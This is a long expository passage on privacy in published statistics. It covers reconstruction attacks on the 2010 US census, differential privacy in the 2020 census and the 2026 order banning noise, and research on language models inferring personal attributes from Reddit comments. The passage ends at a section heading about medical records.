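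Nobody can ask about every group, since even 100 people form more groups than a computer could get through. But random groups work almost as well if the errors are small compared with $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about 100,000 of a million people. In a random half of the population, its wrong 1s and wrong 0s may largely cancel out, but its total will typically still differ from the true one by about 160. If the guardian's errors never exceed 10, an answer can be consistent with the candidate only when that difference is 20 or less, which happens about one time in ten. Half a million random questions will almost certainly eliminate every list that is this bad. With more questions, the reader can find a good list without searching through them all, by using linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of inequalities. It allows fractions between 0 and 1,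 which the reader rounds at the end.

A guardian that answers many questions therefore needs errors of around $\sqrt{n}$ in a good share of its answers. In *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) point out that this is only about 1,000 in a database of a million, which they consider acceptable in many situations. That is reasonable for national totals, but by the same rule of thumb, a count for a block of 16 people would be off by about four.

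The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular set of published tables is enough for reconstruction. It was seven years old when the Bureau took the 2010 census. By 2017 the Bureau's chief scientist, John Abowd, called it "the death knell" for detailed public tables as agencies had traditionally prepared them, and his team was about to test that claim on the Bureau's own tables.

### The Bureau attacks its own tables

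Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the published sets of tables. Combining those for blocks gives 38 age groups, two sexes, 63 race categories and a yes or no for Hispanic origin, so a resident can have any of 9,576 combinations. Let $x_r$ be the unknown number of residents with combination $r$. Each published count $c_j$ adds up some of these unknowns,

$$\sum_r a_{jr}\, x_r = c_j, \qquad x_r \in \{0, 1, 2, \dots\}$$

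where $a_{jr}$ is 1 if combination $r$ belongs in that count and 0 if it doesn't. The team gave these equations to a commercial solver, block by block and tract by tract.

Some blocks can be reconstructed without a solver. One in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables together show a White, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one set of 16 records fits its tables. The only man aged 67 to 69 in that set is White. A reader who knows the man's name, address and age can add his race and be certain that it matches the swapped file.

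Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a "practically infinite number" of reconstructions fit the tables, and that the Bureau had picked one. The objection is serious because a reader who can't choose among many very different solutions has learned little. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much any two solutions for a block could differ. They found that 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97.2 million people, had only one solution. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could differ from the swapped file. The calculation uses only public tables, so any reader can tell which blocks have a single solution.

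These figures count an age as correct if it falls in the right age group. Muralidhar's objection still applies to exact ages. The rebuilt records matched people's original answers in 91.9% of cases by age group, but only 46.6% by exact age.

In an earlier run, the team had left out two tables about race and could be certain of 82.9 million records. Adding the tables made it certain of another 14.3 million.

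*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) repeats the demographer Steven Ruggles's criticism that, for most of the data, this kind of reconstruction only involves looking things up in tables and needs no optimization. Abowd and colleagues agree that it is often simple, but reply that this makes the attack more worrying because more people could carry it out. Their argument is the stronger one. The attack's simplicity also means that the Bureau's failure had little to do with readers being more capable than the Bureau. The Bureau knew more about its tables than almost anyone, and the theory had been published, but its rules included no test of what the tables revealed in combination.

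*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) stresses that the attack recovers the swapped file. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that Dinur and Nissim's theorem therefore poses no threat to a guardian that alters the records before counting them. The reader recovers only the altered copy, which is harmless if the alterations are strong enough. The argument is sound, but the 2010 alterations were weak, since 96.4% of the swapped records still agreed with the original answers. In the smallest blocks, the rebuilt records agreed with those answers 74% of the time, the same rate as the swapped file, so counting people into tables added no protection there beyond swapping.

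### From records to names

The rebuilt records have no names, so the team tried a linkage attack like Sweeney's. It took names, addresses, sexes and birth dates from four commercial databases bought around 2010 and matched them to the rebuilt records by block, sex and age. Each match attached a race and ethnicity to a name, and the team checked the results against the confidential census answers. Only 37% of the commercial entries agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group, so the team repeated the test with block, sex and age taken from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent outside data.

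The Bureau had reported earlier versions of these results from 2019 on and used them to justify adopting differential privacy for the 2020 census. Researchers who worried about the accuracy of the new data examined the results closely. Ruggles and Van Riper compared the lack of a chance baseline to a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated 10,000 blocks and found that a random combination of age and sex matched a resident 52.6% of the time. When they also assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block, the match rate fell to 40.9%, compared with 46.48% for the Bureau's reconstruction.

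That test somewhat overstates how well chance does, because one resident can match any number of random guesses, whereas the Bureau's method lets each record match only once. Chance also does much worse than the Bureau's reconstruction in blocks with fewer than ten people, where Ruggles and Van Riper's random guesses were right only 2.6% of the time and the reconstruction just over 20%. Ruggles and Van Riper attributed most of the Bureau's errors in these blocks to exact ages, which a reader who knows only a five-year band will guess correctly about one time in five.

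But they were right that the Bureau needed a baseline, and Abowd and colleagues now include one. It assigns everybody the commonest race and ethnicity on the block:

| People and outside data | Correct from rebuilt records | Correct from guessing the commonest race |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 68.5 million (41.2% of attempts) | 76.3 million (45.9%) |
| Everyone, census-quality data | 208.5 million (77.9%) | 205.1 million (76.6%) |
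| People unlike their neighbors, commercial data | 560,000 (95.4%) | 21,000 (3.3%) |
| People unlike their neighbors, census-quality data | 2.30 million (95.2%) | 61,000 (2.5%) |

In the first row, the guess does better than the attack, so readers can learn very little about the danger from headlines about tens of millions of confirmed re-identifications. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* argues that predicting the majority race isn't an attack, because the census is supposed to let people learn what a neighborhood is like. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer add that an attacker can get someone's race right without re-identifying them, since in a block of ten White men aged 44 nobody could tell whose record is whose.

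The last two rows cover a different group of people, who number 3.36 million. They live in blocks with only one solution, are the only resident of their sex and age group, and differ in race or ethnicity from the block's most common answer. On a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" is right for nine people and wrong for the tenth. If the tenth person had not filled in the census form, nothing in the tables would indicate that an Asian resident lived there. Abowd and colleagues sensibly count an inference as a breach only if it depends in this way on the person's own answers.

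However, the 95% covers only the matches that the attack attempted. For about 946,000 of the 3.36 million people, the attack found no rebuilt record to match, presumably because swapping had moved or altered their records. It got the right answer for 68% of the whole group. The team also used the confidential answers to decide who belonged in the group, and in the commercial test it counted only people whom the commercial data placed on the right block. An outsider could do neither and would make more false matches than the table suggests. Still, nothing the critics have proposed comes close to explaining 2.3 million correct answers when the guess is right for only 61,000.

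In response to another commentator, Ruggles argued that an investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data are wrong. His argument holds for exact ages, but with age groups the investigator can identify the blocks that have only one solution and ignore the rest. The investigator still can't be sure whether swapping changed a particular record or whether the address is current, though the Bureau's paper now gives a good idea of how often swapping matters.

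Abowd and colleagues tested whether the Bureau could have kept its old method and used more of it, by swapping half of all households. Matches attempted with census-quality outside data were still correct 78% of the time for people unlike their neighbors, and most of the statistics became far less accurate than under the system the Bureau chose for 2020. Withholding risky figures worked no better. The rules of the 1980 census would have removed up to 87.7% of the block tables that states need to draw voting districts.

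Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that the real cause was the geographic detail. In 2010, swapping had to keep the total population and the number of adults exact in every block, while the Bureau's trial of differential privacy kept only the state totals exact. They call this comparison unfair and ask for an independent one. They are probably right that exact figures for tiny areas did more harm than the choice of method. But those figures also made the tables useful for drawing districts, so this is the conflict Dwork and Naor described between protecting a release and keeping it useful.

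The harm is harder to judge. Ruggles and Van Riper note that the census asks for little that is sensitive, and that voter and property records often contain the same facts. Abowd and colleagues answer that they chose race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and that the household tables could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more tenants than a lease allows. They didn't reconstruct any households, so nobody has shown how often the tables would reveal such facts.

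### Ranking the uncertain records

The Bureau's method is most useful where a block has one solution. Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, tried to learn something from blocks with more than one. Their program starts with a set of random records and adjusts them until their totals match the published ones as closely as possible. It does this 100 times from different starting points, then ranks every record by how often it appeared.

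The invented block shows why this might work. Without the row for renters, the 58-year-old man appears in all 32 solutions and the 7-year-old girl in only one. Records that the statistics force will recur across runs more consistently than records that merely happen to fit. Dick and colleagues justify this mathematically by assuming that each run is a fair draw from all the datasets that could have produced the statistics. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and rely on their experiments as evidence.

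The real census records are secret, so the researchers tested the program on artificial records that the Bureau had released to resemble them, using one tract from each state. They ignored which block each person lived in and checked only the program's top-ranked entries, up to half the number of distinct records in the tract. More than 90% of these entries matched records in the tract. The program did better than guesses based on the makeup of the county, state or country. Guesses based on half of the tract's own records beat it, but not once the program could start from those records too. The program needed only an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card.

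A reader can use the ranking to decide which records to trust more, but not how much to trust them, because calculating the success rate requires the true data. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) reports experiments in which the ranking couldn't guide either re-identification or attribute inference. Both findings can be true because the top-ranked records may largely be common types that several residents share, and being sure that such a record exists exposes nobody. The Bureau's result for people unlike their neighbors is much stronger evidence of harm.

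### Seventy-two years

American law keeps individual census answers closed for 72 years. The National Archives opened the 1950 records in April 2022 and will open the 2010 records in April 2082. In 2019, nine years after the 2010 census, the Census Bureau first reported that the published 2010 tables did not protect individual answers.

A later reader could infer more with the same method and better outside data. The attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 560,000 people unlike their neighbors when it used commercial data from 2010, and of 2.3 million when it used accurate addresses and ages. The tables and the algorithm were the same both times, and the difference came from outside information that the Bureau doesn't control. If someone assembles a better record of where Americans lived in April 2010, from old marketing files or a leaked database, the 2.3 million figure becomes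 the more realistic one.

A solver could also use more tables than Abowd and colleagues did, since they used 34 of the 180 sets that the Bureau published. Readers can add the others at any time, and each accurate table they add either reduces the number of possible solutions or leaves it unchanged.

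## Noise in the 2020 census and the 2026 order against it

The Census Bureau's 2010 privacy rules provided no way to measure how much all the published tables revealed together. For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy, which puts the same limit on what every reader can infer from the published figures by adding random noise to them. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method.

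### Comparing a release with and without one person

Dwork and Naor proved that no useful database can meet Dalenius's standard, but their example of Terry Gross's height suggests an achievable goal. Gross is an American radio host, so her height isn't part of the Lithuanian average that revealed it. Neither refusing to take part nor having her record deleted would have protected her.

The reader learned Gross's height from a fact about Lithuanian women, and the database exists to publish such facts. The guardian can still promise that the results would have been almost as likely without Gross's record. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith turned this promise into a definition. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that are identical except for one person's record, which is different or missing in $D'$. A procedure $M$ that publishes partly random results is *ε-differentially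 private* if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

The guardian chooses the number ε (epsilon). If ε is 0, nobody's data can affect the results, so they are private but useless. If ε is 0.1, changing one person's record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely, and if ε is 1, at most 2.72 times. By Bayes's rule, reading the results can multiply a reader's odds on a claim about one person's record by at most the same factor, $e^{\varepsilon}$, if the rest of the data stays the same.

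### A noisy count

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many people in a village have a hereditary disease. The true number is 7, including a woman called Ana. The clinic adds a random whole number $k$, which may be negative, with probability

$$\Pr[k] = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{|k|}$$

The published figure is exactly right one time in three. A reader who already knows the diagnosis of everyone in the village except Ana can tell that the true count is 6 or 7.

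| Published figure | Probability if Ana has the disease | Probability if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

In every row, one probability is twice the other, and the same is true of every figure not in the table. So $e^{\varepsilon} = 2$, ε is about 0.69, and the reader gets one bit of evidence whatever the clinic publishes. After seeing a 7, a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that Ana had the diagnosis will raise that to two thirds, and a reader who thought the chance was 10% will raise it to about 18%. The exact count would have revealed Ana's diagnosis to either of them.

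With this noise, the published figure is wrong by about 1.3 on average, and with an ε of 0.1 it would be wrong by about 10. The error doesn't depend on the size of the population, so an error of 10 hardly matters in a city with 10,000 patients but makes the village's figure useless. Differential privacy therefore distorts statistics about small places and groups the most.

### Why a more capable reader gains nothing

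The *post-processing theorem* states that nothing a reader does with a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee. Let $g$ be the reader's method of drawing conclusions from the result, and let $T$ be any set of conclusions. The results that lead $g$ to a conclusion in $T$ form a set $S$. The definition covers every set of results, including this one, and therefore

$$\Pr[g(M(D)) \in T] = \Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] = e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[g(M(D')) \in T]$$

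The proof makes no assumption about how $g$ works, so $g$ could be a person working by hand, a commercial solver or a language model built in 2080. If $g$ involves chance, the same argument applies to each possible random outcome. The guardian fixed the probabilities when it added the noise, and a later model has only the noisy result to work from.

The reader may also use any outside data that doesn't come from the confidential records. In the attack on the 2010 census, better outside data quadrupled the number of correct inferences about people unlike their neighbors. Under differential privacy, such data would give the reader a better starting guess, but the limit on what the release adds would stay the same. The theorem assumes that nobody can predict the noise. Computers usually produce it with a pseudorandom generator, so in practice the guarantee relies on the same kind of conjecture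 as encryption does.

Under the *composition theorem*, if one release has a limit of $\varepsilon_1$ and another, with separate noise, has a limit of $\varepsilon_2$, the two together have a limit of $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. Because the noise is separate, the probabilities multiply, and so do the factors $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and $e^{\varepsilon_2}$. Suppose the clinic publishes the village's count a hundred times with fresh noise. If a reader averages the hundred figures, the result will round to the true count about 99% of the time. The total ε is then about 69, which is too high to give any practical protection.

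A guardian can therefore limit the total privacy loss in advance, by setting a privacy-loss budget and dividing it among its tables. The more tables it publishes, the noisier each one has to be. The older methods have no comparable budget. EdX had made each of its 17 sets of columns 5-anonymous, but thousands of students were still unique when Cohen combined the sets.

### What the limit doesn't cover

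Differential privacy doesn't stop a reader from applying a general pattern to a particular person. Researchers who tested the 2020 system used its noisy data to predict people's ethnicity from their names and neighborhoods, and concluded that the system "may not provide universal privacy protection". In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and Dwork reply that this conclusion confuses learning a general fact, such as that smoking causes cancer, with learning the medical details of a patient in the study that found it. They point out that the prediction would change if the person moved to another neighborhood.

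They are right about what the definition guarantees, and the Bureau made the same distinction when it counted breaches in its attack on the 2010 tables. But the distinction doesn't help someone whose ethnicity the reader has guessed correctly. A more capable reader may also find patterns that the guardian has never noticed, and differential privacy lets the reader apply them to anyone.

The limit is also weaker for facts that several people share. If five members of Ana's family are in the clinic's data, changing all five records can make a result up to $2^5 = 32$ times as likely, so a reader can learn much more about whether the disease runs in the family than about Ana alone.

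The limit means little if ε is large. With an ε of 10, a reader who gives a claim a 1% chance could become more than 99% sure of it, and the guarantee would still hold. The theorems hold for any ε, so people learn almost nothing from hearing that a release is differentially private unless they also know its ε.

### The 2020 system

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau added noise to thousands of counts at every level from the nation down to the block. Its software, the TopDown Algorithm, then searched for non-negative whole numbers that fitted the noisy counts and were consistent across levels, so that, for example, the counts for a county's tracts would sum to the county's count.

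The Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress, as NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Michigan Public, 2026) points out. It also kept exact the number of housing units in each block and the number of prisons, dormitories and similar facilities. The guarantee doesn't cover anything a reader learns from these exact figures, though a state's population reveals very little about any one resident. The Bureau did add noise to the number of people in each block, which it had not done in 2010.

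For the redistricting tables, the first detailed results, the Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61, with 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for housing. It used bell-shaped noise, for which the limit also needs an allowance for failure, set at one in ten billion. Since $e^{17.14}$ is about 28 million, the theorem alone would allow a reader to go from a 1% guess to near certainty. That is a worst case, because it adds up every table at every geographic level. A reader trying to learn one person's race on one block can use only part of the total, so the real protection was better than the total suggests.

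In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines explains why the number was so high. The Bureau had compared several methods that stopped the reconstruction attack, and differential privacy kept the data most useful. It then chose the parameters that made the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection.

These are sensible reasons for a statistical agency, but they weaken the claim that the 2020 system didn't depend on predicting the reader. At an ε of 17, much of the confidence in the tables has to come from how badly known attacks perform against them. How much risk to accept is also a policy question. Nick Hart (2026) argues in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Bureau staff long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter. Hart heads the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the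 use of public data.

### The dispute over accuracy

Many users thought the 2020 data were too noisy. According to The Markup, states and civil rights groups argued that the changes had compromised the quality of the census and particularly affected minorities. Alabama sued to block the system, but the case was dropped. Mapmakers across the country drew voting districts from the noisy data.

Kiryas Joel, a village in New York State, illustrates what users disliked about the noise. About 33,000 people live there, nearly all of them Hasidic Jews, but the 2020 tables list 17 Native Americans and 12 Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders. Simon Kissane, a commenter on Scott Aaronson's blog, doubts that these people exist, but can't tell whether the figures come from noise, data-entry errors or pranksters. An error of 17 hardly affects the village's total, but it may account for the entire recorded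 Native American population.

The rule against negative counts also tends to inflate the counts of small groups. Suppose a thousand blocks have no Native American residents and the Bureau adds the clinic's noise to each count. About a third of the counts become positive and a third negative. If the Bureau replaces each negative count with zero, the errors no longer cancel out, and the thousand blocks gain about 670 imaginary residents. The published totals must add up, so the software has to take these residents from larger groups or other places. The real algorithm makes subtler corrections, but they bias the counts in the same direction.

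Desfontaines accepts that the 2020 figures were less accurate than those of 2010, but adds that the inaccuracies also became much more visible and so impossible to ignore. Swapping had introduced errors into the 2010 tables too, but the Bureau kept its swapping rates secret, so a user who found an odd figure had little reason to blame the privacy protection.

### The order of 4 June 2026

The Department of Commerce's 2026 order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26), applies to all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release. It defines noise infusion as modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries, and provides that noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product".

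The order's preferred method is *coarsening*, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. The agencies may use *suppression*, or withholding particular values, only as a last resort, if the law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. By its own terms, the order must not be interpreted to conflict with any law, so the Bureau still has to keep census answers confidential.

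The order's text mentions neither differential privacy nor swapping. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't return to the swapping it used in 2010. A list by John Abowd, reproduced in the Data Rescue Project's *The Government Just Banned Math (only mildly hyperbolic)*, names 15 groups of products that use some form of noise. They include every table from the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large yearly survey of households. The order doesn't affect products the Bureau has already published.

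The line between noise and coarsening isn't obvious. Abowd counts random rounding as noise, because whether a figure is rounded up or down depends on chance. The Bureau classes it as coarsening and still allows it. However, Hart reports that each product that uses it needs approval and that the 2030 census can't use it.

### The government's reasons

According to the order, the Commerce Department's primary objective is accurate and objective information. Kristen Eichamer, a department spokesperson, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but gave no examples when asked. In its explanation, the Census Bureau mentions concerns that noise made its figures less accurate and less trustworthy.

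Officials gave a better argument at a statisticians' conference in Boston on 2 August. According to Hart, they said that users can see coarsening and suppression, and so can allow for them. Someone who reads that a town has 40 residents aged 25 to 34 knows which detail is missing, whereas the figures for Kiryas Joel look exact and may be wrong. But this argument works better against swapping than against differential privacy, because the Bureau published the settings of its 2020 noise. Suppression also doesn't give a small county more accurate statistics if it removes all of the county's figures.

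Dwork, Abowd and five other researchers argue in *An American privacy emergency*, published on Aaronson's blog in July, that the order's motive was political. They cite the Center for Renewing America, founded by the White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that leaked plans for 2030 use the order as a reason to stop asking about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The order mentions none of this. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said in Boston that the Bureau hasn't changed its interpretation of the confidentiality law and that the law also forbids publishing data that would allow re-identification through reconstruction.

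### Two breweries and two bottling companies

Dwork and colleagues also make a technical objection, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In their example, a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are publicly owned. The agency can't publish any single company's workforce, so it coarsens, and every total it publishes covers two companies. With invented numbers, the tables might look like this:

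| Companies covered | Employees |
|---|---|
| Both in North Bend | 17 |
| Both in South Bend | 29 |
| Both breweries | 32 |
| Both bottling companies | 14 |
| Both publicly owned companies | 21 |

The totals for the breweries and the publicly owned companies add up to 53. That sum counts the North Bend brewery twice, and the South Bend brewery and bottling company once each. Subtracting South Bend's 29 leaves twice the workforce of the North Bend brewery:

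$$\frac{32 + 21 - 29}{2} = 12$$

The other three follow by subtraction. The North Bend bottling company has 5 employees, the South Bend brewery 20 and the South Bend bottling company 9. Each total was coarse enough by itself, but the agency hadn't checked them in combination.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that coarsening can't be fixed, which seems too strong for this example. If the agency withholds the total for publicly owned companies, the other four totals are consistent with the North Bend brewery having anywhere from 3 to 17 employees. Rounding every total to the nearest ten would also prevent an exact answer.

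But the owner of the North Bend brewery already knows that it has 12 employees, and can work out the other three from the four exact totals that remain. Withholding the fifth total protects the companies from a stranger but not from a competitor. Rounding protects them better from the owner, but any further total the agency publishes may narrow the range again. The agency has to consider who might read the tables and what each reader already knows.

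Adding noise to every total would give the competitor only estimates, and the agency could calculate beforehand how precise they can be. But hiding a company of 20 people takes far more noise than hiding one person, and in a small county that much noise could overwhelm the totals.

### What the Bureau will stop publishing

Cook and his deputy, Michael Lachanski, said in Boston that the Bureau isn't discontinuing any product because of the order. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, said of the loss of detail, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) describes the session as an admission that the ban will make some data impossible to publish. Both accounts can be true if the Bureau keeps a product but publishes much less data in it.

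Redistricting tables are the clearest case. Jarosz and colleagues report that officials said the Bureau last published them without noise in 1980. The 1980 tables had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and data on individual blocks only in some areas. Abowd told NPR he was "pretty sure" that most mapmakers would find such coarse data unusable. Jarosz, who studies public data at Georgetown University, warned that some counties with only a couple of hundred residents might disappear from the published data.

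The Census Bureau had not committed to differential privacy for every figure. Before the order, its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* described a comparison of ten methods for protecting each block's total population, including suppression, rounding and three kinds of swapping. The order ruled out most of those methods before the Bureau had finished planning for 2030.

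The American Community Survey was the first large product affected. On 4 August the Census Bureau announced that it couldn't yet give a release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. It published them on 29 October, and CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) describes them as the survey's first release under the new policy. But these estimates cover only the more populous areas, where coarsening does the least damage. According to the Bureau's notice of the release, the main estimates are limited to areas with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set to those with at least 20,000.

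The five-year estimates combine five years of answers and cover much smaller areas. On 4 December the Census Bureau said it was working toward releasing the estimates for 2021 to 2025 in January 2027. Even these will be a weak test of the policy, because the Bureau had already protected four of the five years of data with the older methods. The first five-year release without any noise is due for 2029.

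For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish trial data in mid-2027 and make its decisions in 2028. A new administration could revoke the order in 2029, but it would then have little time to design and test another system.

### Judging readers again

Under differential privacy, the Bureau had to decide how much risk to accept, and the theorems capped the risk from any reader at that level. Under the order, it also has to work out how much risk each table creates. An age band may protect people from one reader but not from another who has a better address list or combines more tables. Coarsening has no equivalent of ε that the Bureau can add up across releases, and according to Hart, officials haven't said what method will replace this accounting.

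Withholding a figure still hides it from any reader, provided nobody can calculate it from the figures that remain. To prevent such calculations, agencies often have to withhold other figures that would be harmless on their own. The order allows withholding only as a last resort, so the Bureau must first look for a coarser version that it believes is safe.

Jarosz and colleagues report that risk assessments will guide these decisions case by case, and that Bureau leaders acknowledged rapidly advancing AI tools make the risk harder to model. The trial data should help outside researchers measure how well the proposed protections work, because the Bureau plans to include a simulated version of the confidential census file. But those researchers can only try the attacks they know in 2027, and under the 72-year rule, answers to the 2030 census must stay confidential until 2102.

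## Personal details inferred from online posts and de-identified medical notes

Nobody can list every detail in ordinary writing that might reveal something about the writer. A complaint about traffic, for example, may reveal the writer's city, but only to a reader who knows how people drive there. Published statistics are easier to check, because a statistical agency can list every figure it publishes and, with enough effort, calculate what the figures reveal together.

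Computer scientists were guessing authors' age or sex from their writing well before language models could. They usually trained a separate program for each attribute on labeled examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, a year before their work on anonymizers, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) took the much simpler approach of asking ready-made language models to guess such attributes from what people had written on Reddit.

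### Guesses from Reddit comments

The comments came from 520 users and dated from 2012 to early 2016. Two members of the team read them and, where they could, labeled each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They could search the web and see which forum a comment came from, while the models got only the text and its date. The test used the 1,066 labels that the two were at least quite certain of, about two per user.

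GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%), where it had to choose among five bands.

Accuracy rose with general capability. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 66%. GPT-4 also beat specialized software. The best program in a 2018 competition to guess the sex of Twitter users was right 82% of the time, and GPT-4 reached 90% on a similar sample without any training for the task. A guardian who monitored profiling software would have missed this ability because it appeared in a general-purpose chatbot.

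The two labelers needed about 112 hours, which would have cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took less than half an hour and cost about $20, or four cents per user. At four cents per user, someone could afford to profile a whole forum, while few people would pay an investigator to profile even one random commenter.

The researchers illustrated such inferences with invented comments that resemble the real ones and contain clues that no list of identifiers includes. In one, someone complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, where drivers at some intersections turn right from the left-hand lane. In another, someone in Switzerland mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is military recruit school, which is mandatory only for men, so the writer is male.

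Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that deleted every place, person, organization, event, date, age and number it detected. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text that should no longer mention any places. Across the five attributes that the tool covers, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on details that users had stated outright. On the hardest inferences, it fell only from 69% to 62%, a difference of one answer out of 13, judging by the label counts.

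GPT-4 is now several generations old, but this test can't show how much its successors have improved. The researchers kept the comments private to protect the users. Scores also have little room to rise, since GPT-4's first guess was already right for 92.7% of the labels that a second person had checked and agreed with. And the test has no labels for anything that both people missed, so it can show that a model has caught up with them but hardly how far it has surpassed them.

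A reader can also ask questions. Staab and colleagues simulated this by having one copy of GPT-4 chat with another that played a made-up person. They instructed the second copy not to state the person's location, age or sex in an obvious way. The questioner guessed these correctly 59% of the time. The guardian and the reader were equally capable, but this was a weak test of hiding because the prompt also told the second copy to be specific and to let the person's profile show.

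### What writers expect a model to infer

Usually, only the person who writes an online comment protects the personal details in it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well 240 Americans could judge what a language model could infer from a comment. Each participant read four short comments from SynthPAI, a public set of artificial comments that researchers can use in place of private data. A model could infer exactly one of eight personal attributes from each comment, and participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of the eight.

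Participants recognized the right attribute 48% of the time. Random ratings would have scored 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. They did best on location and worst on occupation, which only 21% recognized. Of all participants, 8% got all four comments right and 14% got none. People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely did.

Complacency doesn't explain this, because participants also raised many false alarms. For some comments, more than half of the participants flagged an attribute that wasn't inferable. They knew that models can infer personal details but were bad at judging which ones.

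The researchers then told participants which attribute the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. These rewrites worked 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given much the same instructions, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that detects and replaces personal information, succeeded at most 24% of the time, counting only the comments where it found something to replace. In real life, writers would do worse than 28%, because nobody would tell them which attribute was leaking.

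The failed edits usually left the telling detail in place. One comment began "MBA felt right" and said the degree had opened doors "career-wise" and personally. Changing "MBA" to "my degree" worked for one participant, but another deleted "career-wise", which didn't help. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake with a comment about the ghost of an executed monarch in the Munich Residenz. It replaced the building's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch's ghost, which few palaces have. A participant hid the city by writing "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and removing the mention of ornate halls.

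Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. Among the edits that Wang and colleagues analyzed in detail, it worked 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general and 71% for making the text ambiguous. These rates are too high because the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of successful and failed edits. The 71% also comes from only about 14 edits. The ranking is still plausible, because a paraphrase keeps the facts that the model reasons from.

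Successful edits changed the meaning more than failed ones, but typically not by much. As with the comment about the first iPhone, someone who knows where a leak is may be able to fix it with little change to the meaning.

Some of the failures may not be real leaks. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still inferred that the writer was married, on the grounds that people who mention family often are. That inference rests mostly on base rates, which editing the text can't change.

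The participants were also editing artificial comments by strangers. People editing their own posts would know which facts they wanted to hide, which should help. But they might find it harder to notice the clues, because a hook turn seems ordinary to someone who drives in Melbourne.

### Two ways to de-identify a medical record

Hospitals have more at stake than Reddit commenters and can use professional tools. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) describes the two ways HIPAA allows them to de-identify records. Safe Harbor requires them to remove 18 kinds of detail. Expert Determination requires an expert to certify that the risk of re-identification is very small, but doesn't prescribe a method.

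Under the expert route, the expert has to consider what an "anticipated recipient" could do with the data and other reasonably available information. Safe Harbor requires only that the hospital has no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains. Under US health department guidance, merely knowing about published re-identification methods doesn't count as actual knowledge, so a hospital can read about a new attack, do nothing about it, and still comply.

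The department concedes that both routes leave some risk, as the software vendor IntuitionLabs points out. IntuitionLabs also cites a field study in which Sweeney correctly named 25% of the participants in a dataset that met Safe Harbor. The confirmed rate in the government's own test was 0.013%. Datasets that follow the same rule can evidently carry very different risks, depending on what else they contain.

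### What a small model found in New York

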